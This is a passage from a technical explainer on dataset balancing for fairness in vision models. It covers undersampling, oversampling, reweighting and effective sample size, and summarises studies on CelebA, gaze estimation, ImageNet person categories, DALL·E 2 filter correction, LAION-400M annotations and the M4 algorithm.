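Lafargue and colleagues compared audit results with those from fully hand-labelled data to find out how many human labels an audit needs. On the generated faces, the parity test falsely detected a difference in 4 of 75 cases, even though some of these audits used only 100 human labels. The equal representation test did so in 11 of 70 cases, and its results appeared to stabilise only with 1,000 or more labels. Checking combinations of two attributes takes more labelled faces than checking one attribute, because each combination contains fewer people.

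## Correcting skew by removing, repeating or weighting images

A developer who has measured a skew can correct it without new photographs by changing how much the existing ones count in training. The table shows what dropping, repeating and weighting images would do to the invented dataset of 10,000 faces if the target were equal shares for the four groups.

| Group | Images | Images kept after dropping | Times each image appears after repeating | Weight of each image |
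|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 5,400 | 200 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Women under 60 | 3,600 | 200 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Men over 60 | 800 | 200 | 6.75 | 3.13 |
| Women over 60 | 200 | 200 | 27 | 12.5 |
| Size of training set | 10,000 | 800 | 21,600 | 10,000 |

### Dropping images

Dropping images, also called undersampling or subsampling, means keeping a random selection from each group that is too large. The scarcest group limits the size of the result. If group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> images and a target share of *t*<sub>g</sub>, the largest dataset that meets the target has

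*N* = min (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *t*<sub>g</sub>)

images. With equal shares, the 200 women over 60 limit the dataset to 200 / 0.25 = 800 images, so the developer discards 92% of the faces. A target closer to the original shares wastes less. If men and women over 60 should each make up 5% of the dataset and the two younger groups 45% each, the limit is 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 images.

Balancing one attribute can worsen the skew in another. Dropping 2,400 men at random would leave 3,800 men and 3,800 women, but it would also cut the number of men over 60 from 800 to about 490. The share of people over 60 would fall from 10% to about 9%.

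### Repeating images

Repeating images, or oversampling, keeps every photograph and copies those from the smaller groups. To match the 5,400 younger men, each woman over 60 has to appear 27 times. The training set more than doubles, which makes each pass through it slower. Developers usually crop or mirror pictures at random during training, so the copies differ slightly, but they still show the same women.

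Training software rarely stores the copies. It can get the same balance by repeatedly picking a group at random and then an image from that group.

### Weighting images

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by its group's target share divided by its actual share. For women over 60 this is 0.25 / 0.02 = 12.5, and for men under 60 it is 0.25 / 0.54 = 0.46. The actual shares then cancel out of the average loss:

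*L* = *p*<sub>1</sub>(*t*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>)*L*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(*t*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>)*L*<sub>2</sub> + … = *t*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + …

In the earlier example of a dataset split 95% to 5%, training favoured a change that lowered the larger group's loss by 0.01 and raised the smaller group's by 0.15. With equal target shares, the same change raises the average loss by 0.07, so training avoids it.

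*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) shows that repeating and weighting produce the same loss on average. They can still behave differently because networks train on small batches of images, although developers often treat them as interchangeable. In the invented dataset, about half of all randomly chosen batches of 32 would contain no women over 60. With weighting, a picture of an older woman would count 12.5 times when it did appear, so the training signal would be erratic. Picking a group at random for each image would instead put about eight older women in every batch.

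The best method can depend on the size of the dataset. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) used weights for two small datasets, because dropping images would have left too few. For CelebA, with 162,770 training images, it dropped images because very large weights made training unstable. Where the dataset was large but some groups were tiny, it removed images from the big groups and repeated images in the small ones to bring both towards a middle size. If that size were the geometric mean, each group in the invented dataset would have about 1,330 images, and each older woman would appear 6.6 times instead of 27.

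Developers sometimes balance the labels as well as the groups so that, for example, half of each gender's scans show a disease. This can distort a model's predictions. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* cites research in which repeating cases of a rare outcome led models to overestimate its risk. Balancing only the groups avoids this problem because it leaves the disease rate within each group unchanged.

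Weights can also correct for more than one attribute at a time. The M4 algorithm of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues sets them to correct group shares and associations together.

### Effective sample size

Weighting keeps all 10,000 images, but the average loss then depends heavily on a few of them, which makes it less precise. Effective sample size measures this cost. Suppose the losses on different images, *x*<sub>i</sub>, are independent and all have variance σ². Their weighted average is Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>, which has variance

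σ² × Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>² / (Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>)²

An ordinary average of *n* images has variance σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = (Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>²

In the invented dataset, the weights in each group add up to 2,500, so Σ*w*<sub>i</sub> is 10,000. The sum of the squared weights is 2,500 × (0.463 + 0.694 + 3.125 + 12.5) = 41,956. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 41,956, or about 2,380.

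By this measure, weighting retains about three times as much information as cutting the dataset to 800 images. Repeating images gives the same figure as weighting, because a copy is not a new observation. The 200 older women account for about three quarters of the remaining variance, so more photographs of younger men would barely reduce it. Adding 600 photographs of older women and recalculating the weights would raise the effective sample size to 5,400.

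The formula overstates how precisely the images estimate an average loss if a dataset has many photographs of the same person, because the losses on those photographs are not independent. It also does not predict how well a network trained on the images will work. In some experiments, dropping images has worked better than weighting them.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Weighting an image multiplies its loss, so weights have little influence once a large network's loss on every training image is close to zero.

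A common loss function for choosing between two labels is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), where the margin *m* measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. When *m* is large, the loss is almost exactly *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. Multiplying it by 27, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights in the invented dataset, has the same effect as reducing the margin by 3.3:

27*e*<sup>−*m*</sup> = *e*<sup>−(*m* − 3.3)</sup>

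A shift of 3.3 matters a lot early in training, when margins are around 2. But once the network labels every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its outputs. When the margins reach 100, the same shift hardly changes where the network draws the boundary between the two labels.

Mathematicians have proved that if some boundary separates the training images perfectly, this kind of training leads a linear classifier to the same boundary with or without weights. That boundary is the one farthest from the nearest images on either side. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

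*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found the same fading in experiments with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

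Dropping images can still make a difference in a network that fits everything, because it can remove the very images that determine the boundary.

### Tests on hair colour

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared dropping with weighting on CelebA. The task was to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair. The training images were very unevenly divided:

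| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can do well on men by labelling them all "not blond" and memorising the 1,387 exceptions. Classifying by the hair itself may require more memorisation, because hair colour is ambiguous in some pictures from every group. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large networks tend to learn whichever solution requires them to memorise fewer images. Here, that solution is to use gender as a shortcut, which fails on blond men outside the training set.

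With weighted training, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Larger networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. The researchers then cut every group to 1,387 images, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted network's 11.3%.

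Cutting the groups to equal size stops gender from helping a network predict hair colour. Half of the men in the subset are blond, so a network that relied on gender would have to memorise about half of the images.

In simulations, large networks no longer did worse than small ones when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers removed the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues also proved for a simplified linear model that, under certain conditions, the worst-group error is at least two thirds if the model has enough capacity to memorise images, and below a quarter in a comparable case where it does not. The proof covers extreme imbalance, with at most one training example in 2,001 from the minority groups.

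In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned both methods carefully and found a smaller difference between them. Their weighted method picked examples from small groups more often instead of multiplying the loss. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method on CelebA, on Waterbirds (pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and on two text datasets. They also tested group DRO, a more complex method that keeps shifting weight towards whichever group has the highest loss.

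| Method | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Average of four datasets | Change in average without strong regularisation or early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7% | 85.5% | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Weighted sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 78.4% | −12 points |
| Dropping images | 85.6% | 89.1% | 78.8% | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.5% | −10.3 points |

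The three balancing methods did not differ significantly on either image dataset. Group DRO's higher average came from one of the text datasets. Chaudhuri and Ahuja (2023) cite these results to support their view that no sophisticated method has a clear advantage over simple subsampling.

The methods differed mainly in how much care they needed. With weighted sampling, worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then fell, so the researchers had to stop training at the right moment. Dropping images gave stable results over long training runs and was much faster, taking 5 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 33 for weighted sampling. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying dropping images first.

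Stopping early makes weighted sampling more like dropping images, because some images are never drawn. In 10,000 balanced draws from the invented dataset, each older woman would appear 12.5 times on average, but only about 37% of the younger men would appear at all.

Stopping training early is riskier without any balancing. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) found that networks learned small groups much later than the rest of the data. With strong imbalance in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the smaller group could need more than 400% extra training to catch up.

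These experiments do not show that dropping images is best for every kind of skew. In CelebA, gender predicts the label, so balancing removes a misleading shortcut. If older women are scarce but no more likely than anyone else to have a particular label, there may be no such shortcut to remove, and dropping images mainly reduces variety. Idrissi and colleagues also started with networks already trained on ImageNet, so the networks could learn a simple task from very few new images, only 224 in the balanced version of Waterbirds. An image generator trained from scratch would need far more than that to be useful.

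### How many group labels the methods need

Balancing groups requires a group label for every training image, which can be expensive or legally difficult to obtain. A cheaper option is to balance only the labels the model is learning, such as blond and not blond. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, sampling each of these labels equally often raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%. Balancing the labels by dropping images lowered it to 69.6%, possibly because random cuts sometimes removed most of a small group.

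All these methods still used group labels in the validation set, a separate set of images for choosing the training settings. When the researchers instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Labels on a fairly small validation set may therefore be more useful than labels on the whole training set.

Another way to use fewer labels is to train a network on all the data, then retrain only its last layer on a small balanced set. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weights each feature to produce the answer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why this works. They varied the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger ones, both in the original training data and in the retraining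 set. Retraining generally helped only when the retraining set was better balanced.

The retraining images for CelebA came from half of the validation set. That half would contain about 91 blond men, so a perfectly balanced version would have only about 364 images.

Hill and colleagues also compared balancing methods when training full networks. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training when they repeated or weighted images, but not when they dropped them. Dropping images also worked best when they retrained only the last layer. The comparison supports the earlier preference for dropping images on this dataset, but it uses the same hair-colour task.

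More elaborate weights have brought only small gains. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calculates a weight for each image rather than for each group. Across two image and two text datasets, this method improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point over retraining the last layer on balanced data with the same number of group labels.

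The choice of groups can determine whether resampling helps. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) divided the same datasets into groups in different ways before resampling them. Resampling by some divisions improved accuracy for the worst-performing group, while resampling by others made it worse than with no correction.

### A test on gaze estimation

Gaze estimation software uses a picture of a face to predict where the person is looking. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested balancing on this task, in which the answer is an angle rather than a label. They used the Gaze360 dataset, which has 118,650 images of people they labelled Caucasian, 64,041 of people they labelled Asian and 12,950 of people they labelled Afro-American. Men and women have similar shares of the images.

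The researchers trained five existing models without correction, then with each of three correction methods: repeating images, sampling small groups more often, and weighting the loss. The table gives the average error in degrees for two of the models on Gaze360.

| Model and group | No correction | Repeating | Weighted sampling | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureGaze, Caucasian | 10.71 | 10.65 | 11.03 | 10.77 |
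| PureGaze, Afro-American | 12.25 | 11.80 | 11.69 | 11.99 |
| CrossGaze, Caucasian | 9.84 | 9.96 | 10.06 | 9.94 |
| CrossGaze, Afro-American | 10.69 | 11.46 | 11.26 | 10.69 |

All three methods narrowed the error gap for PureGaze. Weighted sampling narrowed it most, from 1.54° to 0.66°, but about a third of this change came from a higher error for Caucasian people. Repeating images made CrossGaze worse for both groups and widened its gap from 0.85° to 1.50°.

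Akgül and colleagues made 160 comparisons across the five models, using four pairs of groups, two datasets and four measures of fairness. Weighted sampling and weighted loss each improved fairness in 77 comparisons and repeating images improved it in 68, but fairness got worse in many of the others.

Some of the improvements in fairness were not useful. With a weighted loss, the error of the MCGaze model rose from 11.3° to 18.3° for Asian people and from 10.3° to 18.5° for Caucasian people. This counted as an improvement because the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, even though the model had become much less accurate for both.

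The researchers suggest that the skew in numbers was only part of the problem. If poor lighting or low contrast hides the eyes in many images of one group, giving those images more weight may just make the model fit noise. Groups may also have been photographed in different surroundings, and equalizing the number of images would not correct that. Gaze360 also has many images of each person, so repeating them adds even less variety than the number of images would imply. The researchers did not test whether dropping images would have worked better.

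### Removing categories from ImageNet

Developers can also remove whole categories of images. Yang and colleagues did this for ImageNet, which had 2,832 categories of people with about 1.2 million images. Twelve graduate students flagged category names that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, and names that could offend if a model applied them to the wrong person, such as those for religious groups. They judged 1,593 categories unsafe, which left 1,239 categories with 577,244 images.

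Online workers then rated how easily each word brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The researchers recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4. This left 158 categories with 133,697 images, about 11% of the original number.

This test can reduce stereotyping, because pictures for an abstract word tend to show whatever a search engine ranks as typical of it. However, it is an imperfect guide to whether a category is visible in a photograph. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know, such as "cotter", a Scottish peasant.

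A network trained on 143 of the safe categories was 63.8% accurate on the easily pictured ones and 53.0% accurate on the rest. But it also scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed artefacts rather than people. A network can therefore score highly on a category even when many of its images are misleading.

Removing categories did not make the remaining 158 representative. In the 139 that had at least 100 images, on average only 6.2% of the images had the label "dark", and women were under-represented overall.

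### Balancing the remaining ImageNet categories

Yang and colleagues proposed a web tool that would balance each category by removing images. A user would choose an attribute and a target, such as equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in a census.

The tool would also withhold 10% of the smallest group to keep users from guessing the labels of the missing images. In a category with 80 men and 20 women, it would return 18 of each, leaving out 62 men and two women. Users would have to request at least two groups, with at least 10 images in each.

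The researchers estimated that the tool could balance gender in 131 categories, skin colour in 117 and the three adult age bands in 81. Some categories cannot meet certain targets. For example, no selection from "baby" could contain equal numbers of children and adults over 65.

The tool would balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would leave too few images. Suppose a category has 100 images, only two of which show dark-skinned women. Equal shares for two genders and three skin colours would allow at most two images in each of six groups, or 12 in total. Such small groups would also make it easier to guess the labels of individual people. The tool could therefore correct the shares of women and of dark-skinned people separately, but not the shortage of dark-skinned women.

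Yang and colleagues considered collecting more images instead, but expected search engines to return similarly skewed results. They did not train a model on the balanced categories, so the project shows how much data would be removed by balancing but not how much balancing would help.

### Correcting a safety filter for DALL·E 2

OpenAI used weights to correct a skew that its filters had introduced into the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. The filters removed violent and sexual images, and OpenAI set them to miss as few as possible, so they also discarded many harmless ones. In total, they removed about 5% of the dataset.

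To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the original data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

The filters examined images rather than captions, but counting words in the captions gave a simple measure of what had been removed. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. The much larger change for "a ceo" suggests that a small overall shift can hide a bigger one in particular settings, though OpenAI did not report the shift in images of chief executives. To explain why "woman" fell more than "man", OpenAI suggested that the original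 data may have shown women in more sexualised contexts and that the filters themselves may have been biased.

OpenAI illustrated its correction with a hypothetical dataset of half cat and half dog pictures. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the weight of each remaining dog picture restores the original balance.

The method did not need labels for cats and dogs, or for women and men. OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and the classifier estimated the probability that an image came from the unfiltered one. Each image's weight was the odds:

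weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the probability was 0.8, the weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the animal example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so their odds are (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. For cats, the odds are (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Dogs therefore get twice the weight of cats, which makes up for there being half as many of them in the filtered data.

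OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a simple linear model on top of a small version of CLIP. A classifier that reproduced the filter exactly would have given every image in the filtered dataset the same odds and the same weight, because they had all passed the filter. A weaker classifier can only recognise broad types of image that have become scarcer, and it gives more weight to the examples that remain.

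The weights reduced the change in frequency to about 1% for both "woman" and "man". OpenAI also used them to fine-tune the generator trained on filtered data. On the examples where OpenAI had found bias, the results became much closer to those of the unfiltered version.

The weights corrected for the filter's effect, not for skew in the original data. They were designed to restore the balance of the unfiltered version, which already produced more men than women for "a ceo". They could not bring back the variety in the discarded images. Word counts are also an indirect measure, since many pictures of women have captions without the word "woman".

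### Changes in DALL·E 3

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more images in the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The document does not give figures for the improvement or separate the effect of the filters from that of other changes.

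Keeping images that a filter would wrongly remove is better than giving extra weight to the images left after filtering, because it preserves the variety of the wrongly removed images. But DALL·E 3's output was still not balanced. By default, it tended to show people who appeared white, female and young, so the data still led to a skew in ethnicity and age.

OpenAI dealt with much of the remaining skew outside the training data. When a user's prompt did not describe the people in a picture, ChatGPT could rewrite it to specify a more varied group before sending it to the image generator. The rewrite could change the user's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes meant to have none.

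## Balancing what each group is shown with

A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still have association imbalance. Suppose it has 500 pictures of each, and 200 of the women but 50 of the men are cooking. Dropping or repeating pictures by gender alone would leave those shares unchanged, so a model could still use gender as a clue to cooking, especially when the cookware is blurred or out of view.

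Models can also exaggerate the associations in their data. In imSitu, a set of pictures labelled with actions, women appear cooking twice as often as men. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) notes that models trained on imSitu predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

### An early test of balanced labels

Tianlu Wang and colleagues tested whether balancing the labels would remove this effect. They used imSitu and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They kept only images of people and trained a standard network to recognise the objects or actions, but not gender.

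They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the person's gender from the labels alone. In COCO, for example, pictures of plates contain many more women than men, so the label "plate" is a clue that the person is a woman. Half of the attacker's images showed men and half showed women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker's accuracy with the correct labels is the dataset leakage, and its accuracy with the first network's outputs is the model leakage.

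The first network makes mistakes, which would hide some of the clues even if it had no bias. To allow for this, the researchers randomly changed correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's outputs, and measured leakage again:

bias amplification = model leakage − leakage from equally inaccurate labels

Finally, they removed images until each object or action appeared about equally often with women and men, and repeated the test. F1 measures how well the network recognised objects or actions, with 100 as a perfect score.

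| Training data | Images | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Bias amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points | 33.9 |

Balancing brought dataset leakage close to chance but did not reduce bias amplification. Model leakage fell by about 7 points on COCO but only 2 points on imSitu. The networks also became less accurate because they had fewer images to learn from.

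The amplification figures may be too high because the attacker received the correct labels as yes-or-no answers but the network's outputs as continuous scores, which contain more information. This difference would affect the results for both the original and balanced datasets, so it does not explain why balancing failed to reduce amplification.

The researchers' explanation is that a dataset can't be balanced for features that nobody has labelled. Suppose women and men cook equally often in a dataset, and children are often present when someone is cooking. A model could learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model would still predict cooking more often for women.

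Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers blacked out the whole rectangle around each person in COCO, the attacker still guessed the gender correctly 64.0% of the time from the network's outputs. It was right 58.7% of the time when guessing from labels as inaccurate as those outputs, so the surroundings must have contained clues to gender.

Changing the training method worked better than balancing the data. The researchers penalised the network whenever a second network could predict gender from the first network's internal features. This reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively.

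### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

COCO and imSitu are far smaller than the datasets used to train image-text models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and four colleagues labelled the people in a set of about 400 million image-text pairs. Their copy, downloaded in September 2022, contained 90.7% of the original pairs.

A detection program found 276.8 million people. The researchers discarded those whose bounding box had a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left about 200 million people in 107.5 million images.

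To label gender, they ran three AI models that accept both images and text on a sample of 3 million people. The possible labels were female, male, mixed (for a rectangle containing both) and unclear. They then trained a faster classifier for the full dataset on 100,000 examples, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models. For ethnicity, they searched captions for countries and other terms linked to seven categories, and again trained a classifier on examples where the three models agreed.

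The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of its test images and the ethnicity classifier on 87.4%. These images came from the same agreed examples, so they were probably easier than average. On two existing datasets, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

Two people also labelled 648 images by hand. For ethnicity, the average agreement between the classifier and a person was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two people was only 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the categories themselves are quite subjective.

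Men made up about 42% of the people detected and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% were labelled White, roughly four times as many as were labelled Black, the next-largest group. More than half had no clear ethnicity label, so White people made up over half of those with one.

The researchers also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in those images with the whole dataset. The share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high as in the whole dataset (+206%). The shares of men and Black people were about one and a half times as high (+57% and +51%), while those of White and East Asian people were 22% lower. These counts do not distinguish suspects from victims or police officers.

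Captions also differed in tone. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

Some associations may come partly from the labelling. When a person was mostly hidden, the gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If the ethnicity classifier also relied on traditional dress or setting, its labels would strengthen the link between a group and that dress or setting.

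### How well the data predict a model's bias

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether gender associations in the captions predicted those in trained models. They used the 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", that appeared at least 100 times. For each word, they took the matching images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

For CLIP, they measured how similar the model's embedding of each word was to its embeddings of images of women and men:

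model bias = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

A positive score means the model associates the word more with women. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict this score from women's share in the data, and calculated *R*², the fraction of the variation in scores between words that the line accounts for. For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, *R*² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures of women and men they used, and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M.

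They also generated pictures with two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and counted the women. *R*² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the images matching these words showed people who were not white.

The researchers conclude that the data linearly predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in these models, but this does not mean that the data cause that much of it.

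### What a linear fit can show about cause

A high *R*² does not rule out amplification, because *R*² measures only how closely the points follow a line. Suppose women appear in 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the training pictures for four jobs, and in 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the pictures an image generator makes for the same jobs. The points lie exactly on a line, so *R*² is 1, but the generator has doubled every difference from an equal split.

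Other associations could also produce the fit. Pictures of sailors contain ships and uniforms as well as men, and a model could link "sailor" to men through those objects. The Stable Diffusion models learned from parts of LAION-5B, yet their bias correlated strongly with co-occurrence in LAION-400M. This suggests that the measure reflects more than the effect of particular images. Gender shares in one web dataset may reflect how the web generally depicts each role, and so predict the bias of models trained on other web data.

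Labelling errors could also strengthen the correlation, because AI models labelled gender in both the training images and the generated ones. If the models often mistook women in hard hats for men, they would overcount men in construction jobs in both sets.

The other 30% to 40% of the variation includes random error and indirect associations, such as the one between women, children and cooking, so it isn't a measure of amplification either. Allowing for a curved relationship raised *R*² by only one to three points.

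The correlation is still useful evidence, because we would expect it if models learned gender associations from their data. Finding no correlation would have been a serious problem for that theory. But Girrbach and colleagues did not train models on changed data, which is necessary to find out how much bias would disappear with different data.

### How M4 balances groups and labels together

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each image a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. For a given group and label, let:

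- *s* be 1 if the image shows a member of the group, and 0 otherwise
- *π* be the group's target share
- *y* be 1 if the image has the label, such as "pilot", and 0 otherwise

The weights have to satisfy two constraints, where each *ε* is a small tolerance:

group share: |mean of *q*(*s* − *π*)| ≤ *ε*<sub>R</sub>

association: |mean of *q*(*s* − *π*)*y*| ≤ *ε*<sub>D</sub>

In the group-share constraint, each kept image of a group member adds 1 − *π* to the total and every other kept image subtracts *π*, so the total is zero when the group has its target share, *π*. The association constraint computes the same total for only the kept images with the label "pilot", so the group must also have its target share among pilots. When both totals are zero, group membership is statistically independent of the label.

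M4 applies the association constraint to every combination of group and label. Two genders and 50 occupations would produce 100 association constraints, plus two group-share constraints. These may conflict, so the algorithm penalises violations rather than forbidding them. Among the possible solutions, it favours weights close to a chosen average, which avoids discarding some images much more readily than others without good reason. It can also give priority to more useful images.

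Computing exactly which images to keep is too hard for a large dataset. Giving each image a weight between 0 and 1, instead of either keeping or dropping it, makes the problem much easier and allows M4 to update its settings one image at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures, each showing one person, and the target is equal numbers of women and men. These weights satisfy both constraints exactly:

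| | Original women | Original men | Weight for women | Weight for men | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 30 | 70 | 1 | 0.43 | 30 women, 30 men |
| Everyone else | 420 | 480 | 1 | 0.875 | 420 women, 420 men |
| Total | 450 | 550 | | | 450 women, 450 men |

For pilots, the women contribute 30 × 1 × 0.5 = 15 to the association sum and the men contribute 70 × 0.43 × (−0.5) ≈ −15, so they cancel out.

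Randomly dropping 100 men would also leave 450 women and 450 men. But about 57 of the remaining men would be pilots, compared with 30 of the women, so women would still make up only 34% of the pilots.

M4 keeps 900 of the 1,000 images in this example. It cannot keep more and still achieve exact balance, because it can remove images of men but cannot add images of women. Balancing also reduces pilots' share of the dataset from 10% to 6.7%.

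In their main experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also kept 90% of the data, the highest rate at which they could still satisfy the constraints. They inferred gender and occupation from both the image and the caption, because either can be incomplete. For example, the caption for a picture of a female archer mentioned only archery. M4 balanced all the combinations of gender and occupation across the two sources, including gender in the image with occupation in the caption.

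### Results from more than 150 models

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models, most of them CLIP models that each learned from 1 billion image-text pairs. They compared the original data with two corrected versions. One balanced gender and removed its association with occupation. The other also removed the association between gender and 42 objects, such as briefcases, tools and vacuum cleaners. Some models switched between original and corrected data after 10% or 90% of training.

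The researchers measured two kinds of bias in the models. Representation bias is a tendency to favour one gender when an image gives no reason to. To measure it, they had each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which showed people. Association bias is a difference in how strongly a model links women and men to an occupation. They measured this with three sets of pictures of people.

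Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, but its timing mattered only for representation bias. That bias depended largely on the last data a model trained on, even when that data made up only 10% of training. A developer can therefore correct it by training an existing model a little longer on balanced data.

Association bias changed gradually with the amount of balanced training, whether that training came first or last. A short final stage of balanced training therefore removed only a little of the bias, and the researchers recommend using balanced data from the start. The difference may arise because a general preference for "man" is a single tendency that training can change quickly, while occupational stereotypes depend on many separate associations.

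The balanced models could still distinguish women from men about as well as the other models, so their lower bias did not come simply from losing that ability.

### Proxy variables

The 42 objects are proxy variables, which can link a gender to an occupation indirectly. A model might associate pilots with men even if the dataset shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines and machines may appear with men elsewhere in the data. Removing the association between gender and machines should break this link.

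Compared with balancing occupations alone, including the proxies reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse. The researchers think the extra constraints competed with the original ones, so M4 could not satisfy them all. In theory, an incomplete list of proxies can also be harmful, because two indirect links may partly cancel each other out, and removing one would strengthen the effect of the other.

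In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on artificial images in which they controlled every association. A network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five. The researchers covered the top of each image with red or blue noise, and in the original training data the colour usually matched the answer. They tested the network on images without this association.

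| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour associated with the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Colour and answer balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Colour and answer balanced, but another misleading mark present | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Group and answer balanced, but colour dependent on both | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked very well when colour was the only misleading clue. It failed when the researchers added a green cross whose position was also associated with the answer, as an unlabelled proxy might be. It also failed when the colour depended on both the answer and the group. A similar problem could arise in images of people if uniforms varied with both job and gender.

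Real photographs contain many more possible proxies than these digits, and nobody can list them all.

### Effects on accuracy

Balancing improved CLIP's image classification on average but worsened its retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

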